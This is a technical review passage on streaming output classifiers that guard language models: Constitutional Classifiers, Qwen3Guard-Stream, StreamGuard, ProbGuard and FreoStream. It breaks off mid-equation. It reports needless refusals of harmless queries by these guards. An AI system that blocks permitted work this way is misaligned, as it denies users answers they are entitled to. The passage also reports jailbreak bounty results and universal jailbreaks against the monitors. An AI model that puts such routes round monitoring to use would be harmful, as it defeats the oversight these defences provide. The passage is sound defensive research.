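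To measure late detection, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 full outputs from the automated attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. Where the output classifier had stopped a response, they had a language model judge the text up to the stopping point. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts. Those attempts include some that the input classifier blocked before any response began, so late stops must make up a larger share of the output classifier's own stops. If all of the 3.3 per cent that went unblocked were harmful, late stops made up about a quarter of everything that got through.

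### What the first system cost its users

Live traffic is good for measuring refusals because it has the real mix of requests, most of them unrelated to the forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues ran the Haiku-based system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. It increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Given the sample size, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

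An average over all traffic understates how often the classifiers block people who ask about chemistry. Among chemistry questions in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4 per cent in addition to the 3.6 per cent that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder scientific one. The refusal rate also depends on how much the constitution covers. It was about 1.74 per cent on live traffic when the team applied the improved method to the broader weapons constitution from the human test.

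The classifiers added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Very little of that came from streaming. In the traffic used for the estimate, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. The two classifiers were the same size, so the output classifier accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the added cost, and reading the long prompts a second time accounted for nearly all the rest. (The estimate assumes that the output classifier processes each response in one go, so it may understate the cost of scoring token by token.)

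### The successor

An output classifier without access to the prompt cannot recognise a response that is dangerous only in the context of that prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt and then scores the response together with it. This increased the compute required by half, because a larger model now had to monitor the whole response.

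Cunningham's team reduced the computation by arranging the classifiers in a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier scores everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage adds some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the generator's activations into a score. The generator computes these activations anyway while writing, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the result is too high.

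The probe also learns from labels on whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score to 0.5 throughout the opening. This is the correct probability that the exchange will turn harmful, but they count it as an error because the opening itself is harmless. They want the probe to judge the text already written.

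Their remedy is to weight the positions in the loss. They average the log-odds over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed value zₜ at each position, and multiply the cross-entropy at that position by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where the sum runs over all scored positions in the exchange. Consider a harmful exchange with three scored positions and smoothed log-odds of −4, −4 and 4, which correspond to scores of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98. The unweighted average loss is about 2.7, nearly all of it from the two low scores on the harmless opening. With the weights it is 0.02, because the third position carries almost all the weight, and the probe is free to score the opening as harmless. If the exchange had been harmless throughout, the same scores would give a weighted loss of 4.0, so a confident false alarm remains very expensive.

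SCM's consistency term similarly assumes that a harmful response must score high in at least one place. Smoothing also requires the high scores to last longer than a token or two. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, weighting and smoothing each made the probe more robust. Using both worked best, and also beat the cumulative maximum from the first system. The best probe let about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeed, close to the rate for the fine-tuned Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

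Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their rebuilt version of the first design. In the table below, a serious defeat is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious defeats | Attack queries | Refusals on live traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
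| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation on traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original.

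The improvement in refusals is harder to credit to the new architecture. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent, yet the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The refusal rate also depends partly on the chosen threshold, and the team calibrated the earlier systems' thresholds to a target of 0.1 per cent on WildChat. The two advertised figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.38 per cent is an increase over the unguarded model in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries that the final system would have refused during a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every refusal, deserved or not. At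 a rate of one query in 2,000, attempts to misuse the model could be a noticeable part of the total, and the false positive rate would then be lower still.

The final system had one serious defeat in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Per query, that is a little over a quarter of the rate for the rebuilt first design, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as favourable to the final system as 13 to 1 would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. However, the later testers had sample questions, the grading criteria and larger rewards, which should have made their attacks better.

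None of the attacks on the final system got the model to answer all eight questions. For the two-stage cascade, no bounty participant found an attack that drew out answers to all eight with about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

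## Finding the first unsafe token in Qwen3Guard-Stream

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team describe how they searched each unsafe training response for its first unsafe token, using sampled continuations and a second check by a large language model. The resulting boundary labels are safe before that token and unsafe from it onward. Cunningham and colleagues did not need to mark where the harm began, because they changed the loss so that their probe could score a harmless opening low.

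The team used these labels to train Qwen3Guard-Stream, a free streaming guard with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a related model that helped make the labels, moderates full responses. It reads a safety policy and the whole exchange, then writes out its verdict.

### Two heads and three verdicts

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its final layer. At each token the network computes a vector h from the conversation so far. The response head turns it into three probabilities:

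risk = softmax(W_risk · LayerNorm(W_pre · h)).

W_pre and W_risk are learned matrices, LayerNorm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the three results into probabilities for the verdicts safe, controversial and unsafe. A second output picks one of eight kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The prompt head has the same design but its own weights, and it adds a ninth category for jailbreaks.

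The prompt head is trained at a single position, the marker that ends the user's turn, because a prompt is complete when it arrives. The response head is trained on every token of the response, and its loss is averaged over them. With two heads, the guard can label a prompt unsafe and the refusal that follows it safe.

The "controversial" label is for text that some services would allow and others wouldn't. An operator can treat this text as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). The choice matters a good deal for prompts. On prompts from the Aegis collection, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard has an F1 of 85.7 with the strict reading and 75.5 with the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation set, the loose reading scores higher, at 80.3 compared with 74.0. For English responses, the average F1 scores under the two readings differ by only 0.2 points.

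Few training examples were labelled "controversial" at first, so the team created more. They split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one would flag text more readily than the other. Each pair then labelled the opposite half, and any text on which the two disagreed was labelled controversial. Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about which mixture makes the stricter classifier, but only the disagreement affects the labels. In practice, "controversial" means that the verdict depended on the training mixture. That is a reasonable stand-in for disagreement between services, though the team did not consult the services themselves.

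The example code that Qwen publishes with the model picks the verdict with the highest probability. If a token gets 0.40 for safe, 0.35 for controversial and 0.25 for unsafe, the code labels it safe, even though the other two probabilities add up to 0.60. An operator who uses the strict reading, which treats controversial as unsafe, might care more about that sum. They can set a threshold on it and use it as a risk score like those of other guards.

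### Locating the onset

The labelling starts from a response whose overall label is already unsafe or controversial:

1. The team cuts the response after each token, which gives one prefix per token.
2. Several language models continue each prefix. Each continuation is a rollout.
3. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges every completed response, that is, the prefix together with its rollout. A prefix passes if at least 85 per cent of its completed responses come out as unsafe or controversial.
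4. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefixes that passed, without seeing the rollouts.
5. The first token whose prefix fails neither test is the onset. That token and all later ones get the response's overall label, and the earlier ones count as safe.

The 85 per cent threshold comes from pilot experiments, in which it agreed well with human annotations. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many rollouts they sampled per prefix or which models generated them.

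This invented example uses 20 rollouts per prefix, so 17 must be flagged. A user asks how to travel by train without paying, and the generator explains how. The table shows seven of the prefixes, with only the last few words of each.

| The response so far ends with | Flagged rollouts (of 20) | Judge's view of the prefix | Label of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | 14 | not asked | safe |
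| "here's how." | 18 | safe | safe |
| "Inspectors mostly board at big stations." | 15 | not asked | safe |
| "When you see one," | 17 | safe | safe |
| "hide in the toilet" | 19 | unsafe | unsafe (onset) |
| "until the next stop." | 20 | unsafe | unsafe |
| "Have a good trip!" | 20 | unsafe | unsafe |

With rollouts alone, the onset would be at "here's how", where 18 of the 20 continuations explain fare dodging. Nothing improper has appeared by then, so the judge rejects that position. The remark about inspectors lowers the count because a few continuations now recommend buying a ticket. The onset comes at "toilet", assuming no prefix between the rows shown passes both tests. The friendly farewell is also labelled unsafe, which is correct for a boundary label because the text as a whole still contains the advice.

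If the judge that confirms the result were perfect, it could find most onsets without rollouts. Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies each completed response with the prefix included, so if the prefix already contains plain harmful instructions, it should flag nearly all of the rollouts whatever they add. Rollouts help when the judge flags text that a continuation would make acceptable, such as a fraudulent email quoted at length before an explanation of how to recognise it. If more than 15 per cent of the rollouts reach the explanation and are judged safe, the quoted email keeps its safe label for now.

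This takes a lot of computation. A 500-token training response has 500 prefixes, with an average of about 250 tokens still to come, so twenty rollouts from each prefix would total about 2.5 million tokens.

### What the labels take over from other models

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on mathematics. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, wanted to train models that check each step of a solution. A common way to label the steps is to continue the solution several times from each one and count how often the right answer comes out. Zhang's team, also at Qwen, did this with eight continuations per step and was disappointed. They tested how well the resulting models located the first error in a solution:

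| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Their explanation is that rollouts measure whether a solution can still succeed, while the label should record whether the current step is correct. A capable model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak model may fail even when every step so far is correct. Rollouts that test for harm have the same weakness, because their outcome also depends on which model writes them.

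Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions for which rollouts and the judge put the error at the same step. This kept about 40 per cent of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Qwen3Guard also uses both tests, but Zhao and colleagues describe no step that discards a response when the tests disagree. They take the first token that meets both tests as the onset, so disagreement moves the onset later instead of removing the example. The result on mathematical solutions therefore supports their procedure only indirectly.

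It also means that the judge can correct errors in only one direction. If the rollout models write harmful text too often, the judge rejects the early prefixes. If they write it too rarely, the share of flagged rollouts stays below 85 per cent for too long, and the judge cannot correct the late onset. Kavumba and colleagues found that the choice of rollout model matters a good deal for StreamGuard, whose labels are averages over rollouts. When Llama 3 8B wrote all the rollouts, the guard flagged 93.8 per cent of unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9 per cent when Qwen2.5 7B wrote them. The effect on Qwen's boundary labels is probably smaller, because clear harm in the prefix remains in every completed response.

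The two tests are not very independent either. Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained partly on labels chosen by a vote among several Qwen models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, which also confirms the onset. If Qwen's models miss some kind of harm or flag a harmless subject, both tests may well make the same mistake. Both also apply Qwen's policy, which covers copyright violations and false claims about government actions, for example. A service with different rules would need some onsets marked at different tokens.

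The labels also allow only one change per response, from safe to the overall label. If a response is controversial for a paragraph and then becomes unsafe, none of its tokens are labeled controversial. If both tests flag that first paragraph, its tokens are labeled unsafe, and the guard may learn to stop there even under the loose reading.

Boundary labels are clearly better than inherited ones in one respect. Models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, so the team got many of its unsafe responses from models without that training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. With inherited labels, a guard could do well by recognising the style of these models, which is also a risk with Li and colleagues' FineHarm. Boundary labels mark the harmless openings of the same responses as safe, so a guard can't label them correctly from style alone.

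### Two flagged tokens in a row

Qwen's tests use the two-in-a-row rule from the opening section and take the category of harm from the second of the two tokens. The operator chooses either a strict reading, which counts controversial tokens as flagged, or a loose reading, which treats them as safe. If five successive tokens are labelled controversial, unsafe, controversial, unsafe, unsafe, the rule fires at the second token under the strict reading and at the fifth under the loose one.

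The rule suits boundary labels. A guard that reproduced its labels perfectly would flag the first unsafe token and every token after it, so waiting for a second flagged token would delay the stop by exactly one token.

It is harder to say how many false alarms the rule prevents. In the earlier example of independent errors on one token in a thousand, the rule would cut the share of harmless 500-token responses that the guard stops from 39 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the benefit must be smaller. Results without the rule would show how much smaller, but Zhao and colleagues don't give any.

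### What early judgement costs

The two versions of Qwen3Guard allow a fairly direct comparison. These are average F1 scores on six collections of English responses, with the strict reading:

| Parameters | Streaming guard | Full-response moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| 4 billion | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| 8 billion | 80.4 | 83.6 |

The largest streaming guard loses about three points and does slightly worse than the mid-sized one. Zhao and colleagues report a smaller drop of two points because they include prompts and choose the better reading for each test set. Their averages for responses alone drop by 1.8 to 3.6 points across English, Chinese and a multilingual collection.

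Missing context is a plausible cause, but the two versions also produce their verdicts differently. The streaming guard uses a classification head, while the full-response moderator writes its verdict as text. Both receive complete prompts, so comparing their scores on prompts helps test whether the head is the problem. With the strict reading, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard averages 86.7 on English prompts and the moderator 86.2, which suggests it isn't. But the evidence is mixed, because choosing the better reading for each set puts the moderator ahead by 90.0 to 88.3.

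At 8 billion parameters, the loss on responses is under one point on BeaverTails but nearly five on XSTest, which includes many safe responses that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. That suggests false alarms, and an outside test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer harmless prompts on sensitive subjects from four collections, and used GPT-5 to decide which answers the system had needlessly refused. The rate of needless refusals averaged 28.4 per cent with the smallest streaming guard and 17.1 per cent with the full-response moderator of the same size, so a difference of 2.5 points in F1 can accompany a much larger difference in false alarms on difficult material. With the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard, the average was 11.4 per cent.

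Wang's team was promoting its own guard, which it built on the smallest Qwen model. Judging by its definition of a streaming guard, the team may have run Qwen's guards without the two-token rule. If so, Qwen's guards would have raised more false alarms than they do in Qwen's own setup.

To measure timing, Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence of each response, because annotators rarely agree on the exact token. They dropped responses with inconsistent annotations and kept 813. Kavumba and colleagues later used this set to compare Qwen's guard with StreamGuard. The first token the guard flagged was in the marked sentence in about 86 per cent of cases. The other 14 per cent must be a mixture of early stops, late stops and misses, which the figure doesn't separate.

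A further 569 responses include the reasoning that some models write before their answer. For these, the team reports a looser measure, which is whether the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens. It did so in 66.8 per cent of cases, and in the rest it took longer or never detected it. Reasoning is often rambling and informal, which makes it hard for people as well to find where the unsafe content begins.

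A late stop matters less if nobody has seen the text yet. Zhao and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter guard in CARE, a system that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens, deletes text when the guard flags it, and has the generator try again up to five times. On a set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, as judged by a larger Qwen model. When judged by WildGuard, a moderator from another developer, the share rose from 64.7 to 95.7 per cent. The deletions made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

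The team's speed simulation gives only relative times, measured against the time the full-response moderator takes on its first 32-token chunk, so an operator can't tell from it whether the guard would keep up with a given generator. The guard also needs memory in addition to what the generator uses. İSKİ, Istanbul's water utility, made a version of *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B* with the weights compressed to 4 bits each so that the guard and generator can share one graphics processor.

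### The dependence on Qwen's tokenizer

Qwen3Guard-Stream takes in token IDs, the numbers a tokenizer assigns to pieces of text, and these must match the ones Qwen3's tokenizer would assign. If the generator is also a Qwen3 model, the software can pass its token IDs straight to the guard. For any other generator, according to Qwen's model card, the software must turn the output back into text, split it again with Qwen's tokenizer, and feed the new tokens to the guard as they arrive.

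The conversion takes little computation, but it can delay the guard or give it unusual tokens. Suppose a generator writes "overdose" as two tokens, "over" and "dose", while Qwen's tokenizer has a single token for the word. When "over" arrives, the software can't yet determine whether the word is finished. If it passes "over" on immediately, the guard may receive "over" and "dose" as separate tokens, a split that would have been rare in its training data. If it waits until the next word begins, the guard runs about one token behind the generator. With that delay and the two-token rule, the system stops at least two tokens after the onset, plus the time the guard needs to compute its verdict.

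Some characters cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An emoji or a rare Chinese character can take up several tokens, which don't form valid text to convert until the last one arrives. Kavumba and colleagues ran into this problem when they aligned guards with different tokenizers for their tests, and they skipped every prefix that ended partway through a character.

An operator can call the guard less often by sending it several tokens at a time, but the guard then checks some tokens later. One of Qwen's code examples sends the response in chunks of eight tokens, so the guard doesn't see the first token of each chunk until the model has generated the other seven.

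Kavumba and colleagues also object that the labels themselves depend on the tokenizer, because an onset recorded as "token 57" isn't valid for a guard that splits text differently. This seems a minor obstacle. A developer can record the onset as a position in the text, find the token that covers it in the new tokenizer, and label everything from there on as unsafe. They wouldn't have to repeat the compute-intensive work of sampling and judging the rollouts.

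## Predicting how the text will continue in StreamGuard

Zhao and colleagues sampled continuations to find where harm begins, then used a second model to reject every position where the text was still harmless. Kavumba and colleagues omit the second step. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict how harmful a prefix's continuations are on average, so it gives a harmless opening a high score if harm usually follows.

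The target is V(x, prefix), the expected harm score of the finished response over plausible continuations. Nobody can work through every possible continuation, so the team estimates V by sampling. Language models write K rollouts from the prefix, a judge O scores each completed response, and the label is the mean:

V̂ = (1/K) · Σₖ O(x, prefix + rolloutₖ).

If the judge gives only 0 or 1 and finds 5 of 16 rollouts unsafe, the future-risk label is 5/16, or about 0.31. Its standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 16), or about 0.12, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.56. That is imprecise, but an inherited label, which amounts to a single rollout, would have a standard error of 0.46. Halving the error from 0.12 to 0.06 would take 64 rollouts.

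*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents another guard trained on future-risk labels and measures how noisy such labels are. The researchers took ten-token openings written by the model Qwen3-8B and compared labels from a few rollouts with labels from 128. With 16 rollouts, the typical error was 0.07, and 3.6 per cent of the openings were wrongly classed as safe or unsafe. The figures were 0.10 and 5.6 per cent with 8 rollouts, and 0.05 and 2.8 per cent with 32. The typical error is below 0.12 because many openings lead to the same outcome in nearly every rollout.

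A guard can learn from fractions with the usual cross-entropy loss. If the label is v and the guard's score is s, the loss that Huang and colleagues use is

L = −[ v ln s + (1 − v) ln(1 − s) ].

For a label of 0.31, this loss is smallest at s = 0.31. If the guard is trained on many similar prefixes with labels scattered around the true risk, the best score is the average of those labels, which cancels much of the sampling noise. A guard that memorises a single label is still off by only perhaps 0.1, whereas memorising an inherited label pushes the score to 0 or 1.

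### The reference set-up

Kavumba and colleagues took prompts and responses from four public datasets (WildGuard, Aegis2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails). For each prefix, they generated 16 continuations, four from each of four models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard then classified the continuations in its strict mode.

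The team sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts, reasoning that unsafe responses arise only from those. This is nearly true in public datasets, as the counts for Li and colleagues' FineHarm showed. But sampling this way leaves out the harmless pesticide question whose answer drifts into a synthesis route, as well as instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, so StreamGuard can learn little about either from its labels.

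In collections with long responses, the team labelled prefixes densely at the start and more sparsely after that. They also tested variants of this schedule. One labels the first 64 positions and then every fourth, while the sparsest labels only every eighth position from the start. With the sparsest schedule, the guard did as well as the reference, stopping 93.1 per cent of unsafe responses in time compared with 92.6, with almost the same rate of false alarms. For a 500-token response, this schedule requires rollouts from about 63 prefixes instead of all 500. At 16 rollouts per prefix, that means generating about 250,000 tokens instead of 2 million.

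This probably works because a forecast changes little from one token to the next. A boundary label has to identify one particular token, so Zhao and colleagues could not skip positions so freely. (Small differences between the schedules mean little. Labelling every fourth position gave more false alarms than labelling every eighth, which is hard to explain except by chance.)

### Labels that another tokenizer can use

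A future-risk label describes a piece of text, so it doesn't depend on how a guard splits that text into tokens. If 5 of 16 continuations of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" are unsafe, that fraction is the same for every tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues made their labels mainly with Llama 3's tokenizer. To train a guard from another family, they turn each labelled prefix back into text, split it with the new guard's tokenizer, and attach the same number at the end, without sampling rollouts again.

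The converted labels worked about as well as the originals. A guard built on Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters missed 3.5 per cent of unsafe responses, while the Llama guard of the same size missed 5.5 per cent. The Gemma guard stopped slightly fewer in time (92.3 compared with 92.9 per cent), because more of its detections came late. It classified responses slightly better, with an average F1 of 81.3 compared with 80.2. The smallest Gemma guard, with 0.3 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the safe responses in XSTest, which has many harmless answers that sound dangerous. The team attributes this model's weaker results to its size.

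The conversion also allows a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of the labels. Kavumba and colleagues trained a guard on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the same size and family as the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their guard missed 4.7 per cent of unsafe responses and Qwen's missed 9.6 per cent, with false positive rates of 7.2 and 7.1 per cent on XSTest. The two teams used different training texts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Qwen's guard did better on prompts, with an average F1 of 84.7 against 82.3.

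### Results on Qwen's test

The main comparison uses the 813 unsafe responses in which Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence. Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as on time if it comes at or before the end of that sentence, and as late if it comes afterwards. These are the results for the guards with 8 billion parameters, with Qwen's under the strict reading:

| | On time (%) | Late (%) | Missed (%) | False positives on XSTest (%) |
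|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses, and Qwen's guard missed about 64. StreamGuard stopped late at least as often as Qwen's guard, so its lead comes from catching responses that Qwen's guard never flagged. StreamGuard probably does miss fewer responses, but with a sample of 813, its smaller lead in on-time stops could partly be due to chance.

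Every response in this set is unsafe, so a guard that stopped everything at the first token would get a perfect score. The XSTest column is therefore essential for checking false alarms, and it shows no difference between the two guards. A lower threshold would have given StreamGuard more detections but also more false alarms, and there was no such increase on XSTest.

StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 across six collections of responses, compared with 80.4 for Qwen's guard. Most of the gain came from SafeRLHF, where it led by 4.6 points, but it trailed by 1.7 points on HarmBench. Qwen's full-response moderator of the same size still does better. Because Qwen3Guard judged the rollouts, StreamGuard has in effect learned to predict another guard's judgments, including any mistakes.

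These tests record when a guard stops, but they don't show whether a score of 0.31 means that 31 per cent of continuations turn out unsafe. Huang and colleagues tested this for their own guard, ProbGuard, using the Brier score, here the mean squared difference between the guard's score and the share of unsafe rollouts. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014 on one collection and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 0.115. About 0.005 of ProbGuard's error is sampling noise in the labels, which no guard could remove.

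Qwen's guard was bound to do badly here because its developers trained it to report harm already present. A more useful comparison is with a variant of ProbGuard that reads only the tokens the generator chose, while the full version reads the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The variant's error was 0.016, so the future-risk labels seem to account for most of the improvement. The extra probabilities helped more when the guard scored text from Llama 3, lowering the error from 0.029 to 0.023.

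### Averages, extremes and who writes the rollouts

Kavumba and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter guard on labels made in other ways:

| Label | On time (%) | Missed (%) | False positives on XSTest (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 16 rollouts, four models | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| Median | 90.1 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 81.2 |
| Worst rollout | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 79.0 |
| Mildest rollout | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 80.9 |
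| Mean of 32 rollouts, two models | 90.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 81.1 |
| Mean, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 80.9 |
| Mean, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 80.4 |

Taking the worst rollout means labelling a prefix by the most harmful of its 16 continuations. In the example with 5 unsafe rollouts, the label rises from 0.31 to 1. A single unsafe rollout would also give a label of 1, and a prefix with a true risk of 5 per cent has a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one among 16. The guard learns to score unlikely harm as likely, which explains both the extra detections and the extra false alarms. More rollouts would make this worse, since each adds another chance of an unsafe continuation.

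Using the mildest rollout has the opposite effect and makes the guard react later. A prefix gets a high label only if all 16 continuations are unsafe, which usually means that the prefix already contains the harm. This rule resembles Zhao and colleagues' first test, which required 85 per cent of the rollouts to be flagged. With this rule, the guard stopped 9 per cent of the responses in Qwen's test only after the unsafe sentence had ended.

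The choice of rollout model matters about as much. Training on labels from Llama 3 8B alone made the guard quicker to stop than training on labels from Qwen2.5 7B alone, presumably because Llama's continuations were unsafe more often. The guard trained on Llama's labels also had a higher false positive rate, but the rate varied so much between training runs that the difference could be chance. Using 32 rollouts from two models gave worse results than 16 from four, apart from a slightly lower false positive rate. Past a certain point, using more models seems to help more than getting a more precise estimate from the same ones.

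The risk of a prefix depends on which model continues it, so no choice of rollout model is neutral. An operator who knows which generator the guard will monitor could use that generator for the rollouts, as Huang and colleagues do. A guard meant for any generator has to use an average over several, so it will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

### Stopping text that is still harmless

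A guard that acts on a forecast can stop a response that contains nothing harmful so far, which makes the stop hard to explain. When a guard trained on boundary labels stops a response correctly, the operator can point to the offending sentence. With a forecast, the operator can only say that harmful text was probably coming, because the stop prevented the text that would have confirmed it from being generated.

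How much an early stop matters depends on how the response would have continued. If a synthesis procedure was about to follow, stopping three sentences early deprives the user of only three harmless sentences from an answer the system would have cut off anyway. If the response would have ended up safe without the intervention, the user loses a good answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) call such an intervention unnecessary in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

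If the forecast is accurate, there is a limit to how many good answers it can cost. Say the system stops as soon as the risk reaches 0.5. At that moment at least half of the possible continuations are unsafe, so over many responses it stops at most one safe response for every unsafe one. For a prompt with a 10 per cent risk, 1,000 responses include 100 unsafe ones, and the system therefore stops at most 100 of the 900 safe ones, or 11 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9 it stops at most one safe response for every nine unsafe ones, which is 1.2 per cent of the safe ones. Einbinder and colleagues prove the general result. With threshold τ and a prompt whose initial risk is q, the share of safe responses that the system interrupts is at most

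(1 − τ)/τ · q/(1 − q).

If one response in 10,000 is unsafe in ordinary traffic, a guard with a perfect forecast and a threshold of 0.5 would interrupt at most about one safe response in 10,000.

Learned forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the bound then fails. This is a particular concern when a guard is trained on rollouts from models that produce harmful text more often than the one it monitors. In the synthesis example, the risk was 0.15 with a safety-trained generator and 0.70 with one that had no such training. StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, so a guard that had learned to predict 0.70 would stop the safety-trained generator at that opening, even though the generator continues it acceptably 85 per cent of the time.

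Einbinder and colleagues deal with estimation errors by setting the threshold on held-out safe responses from the generator itself, so that interventions affect no more than a chosen share of them. An operator of StreamGuard could do the same. This wouldn't improve the forecasts, but it would keep their errors from interrupting more safe answers than expected, as long as later prompts resembled those that produced the held-out responses.

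Guards trained to recognise present harm also stop early. In their 300 hand-marked responses, Fang and colleagues found that the largest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, like SCM-7B, often stopped before the first unsafe token, which they again attribute to keywords. But all 300 responses later became unsafe, so none of the stops was unnecessary as Einbinder's team defines the term. Reliance on keywords would cause false alarms on safe responses, and on XSTest StreamGuard raises no more of these than Qwen's guard does. The harder cases are probably harmful prompts that a generator sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, because the predicted risk stays intermediate for longest on these.

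### FreoStream's second check

Wang and colleagues' system, FreoStream, uses a prediction to prevent stops. A fast guard scores every token. When it flags one, a second model, the verifier, briefly summarizes how the text will probably continue, reasons about whether the whole text is safe, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both models judge it unsafe. The verifier is the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for this task.

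To train StreamGuard, the researchers collected 6,240 responses that Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard had flagged. Nearly half were false alarms, mostly answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The rest were mainly answers to jailbreak prompts. The researchers cut each response at the point where the guard had flagged it and had GPT-4o predict the rest from the prefix alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches. They then gave GPT-4o the correct verdict and had it write the safety reasoning.

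The verifier reads the same prefix as the fast guard, so it has no additional information about the future, but it uses more computation to work out what the prefix implies. It also predicts only one continuation, while StreamGuard averages over many. For the synthesis opening, the most likely summary is a refusal, and a verifier that predicts a refusal will let the text continue.

Because a block needs both verdicts, the verifier can cancel stops but never add any. The results fit this well. With GPT-4o as the generator, these are averages over four collections of harmless prompts and four kinds of jailbreak:

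| | Needless refusals (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| FreoStream | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 28.7 | 12.0 |
| FreoStream without retraining the fast guard | 7.1 | 17.1 |

With GPT-4o as the generator, the verifier removes about three-quarters of the needless refusals and lets through half a percentage point more attacks. With DeepSeek-R1, needless refusals fell from 19.4 to 9.4 per cent and successful attacks from 8.6 to 6.4 per cent. In the GPT-4o test, needless refusals fell most on OR-Bench, from 49.9 to 11.6 per cent, and OR-Bench also supplied the harmless training prompts. But they fell by roughly half or more on the other three collections, so the verifier has learned more than the style of one dataset.

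The lower attack rate comes from retraining the fast guard. Wang and colleagues credit a method that takes the training gradient from the reasoning examples (the direction in which they would change the guard's weights) and keeps only the part that agrees with the gradient from token-level safety labels. They write the safety gradient as g_s and the reasoning gradient as g_r, and update the guard with

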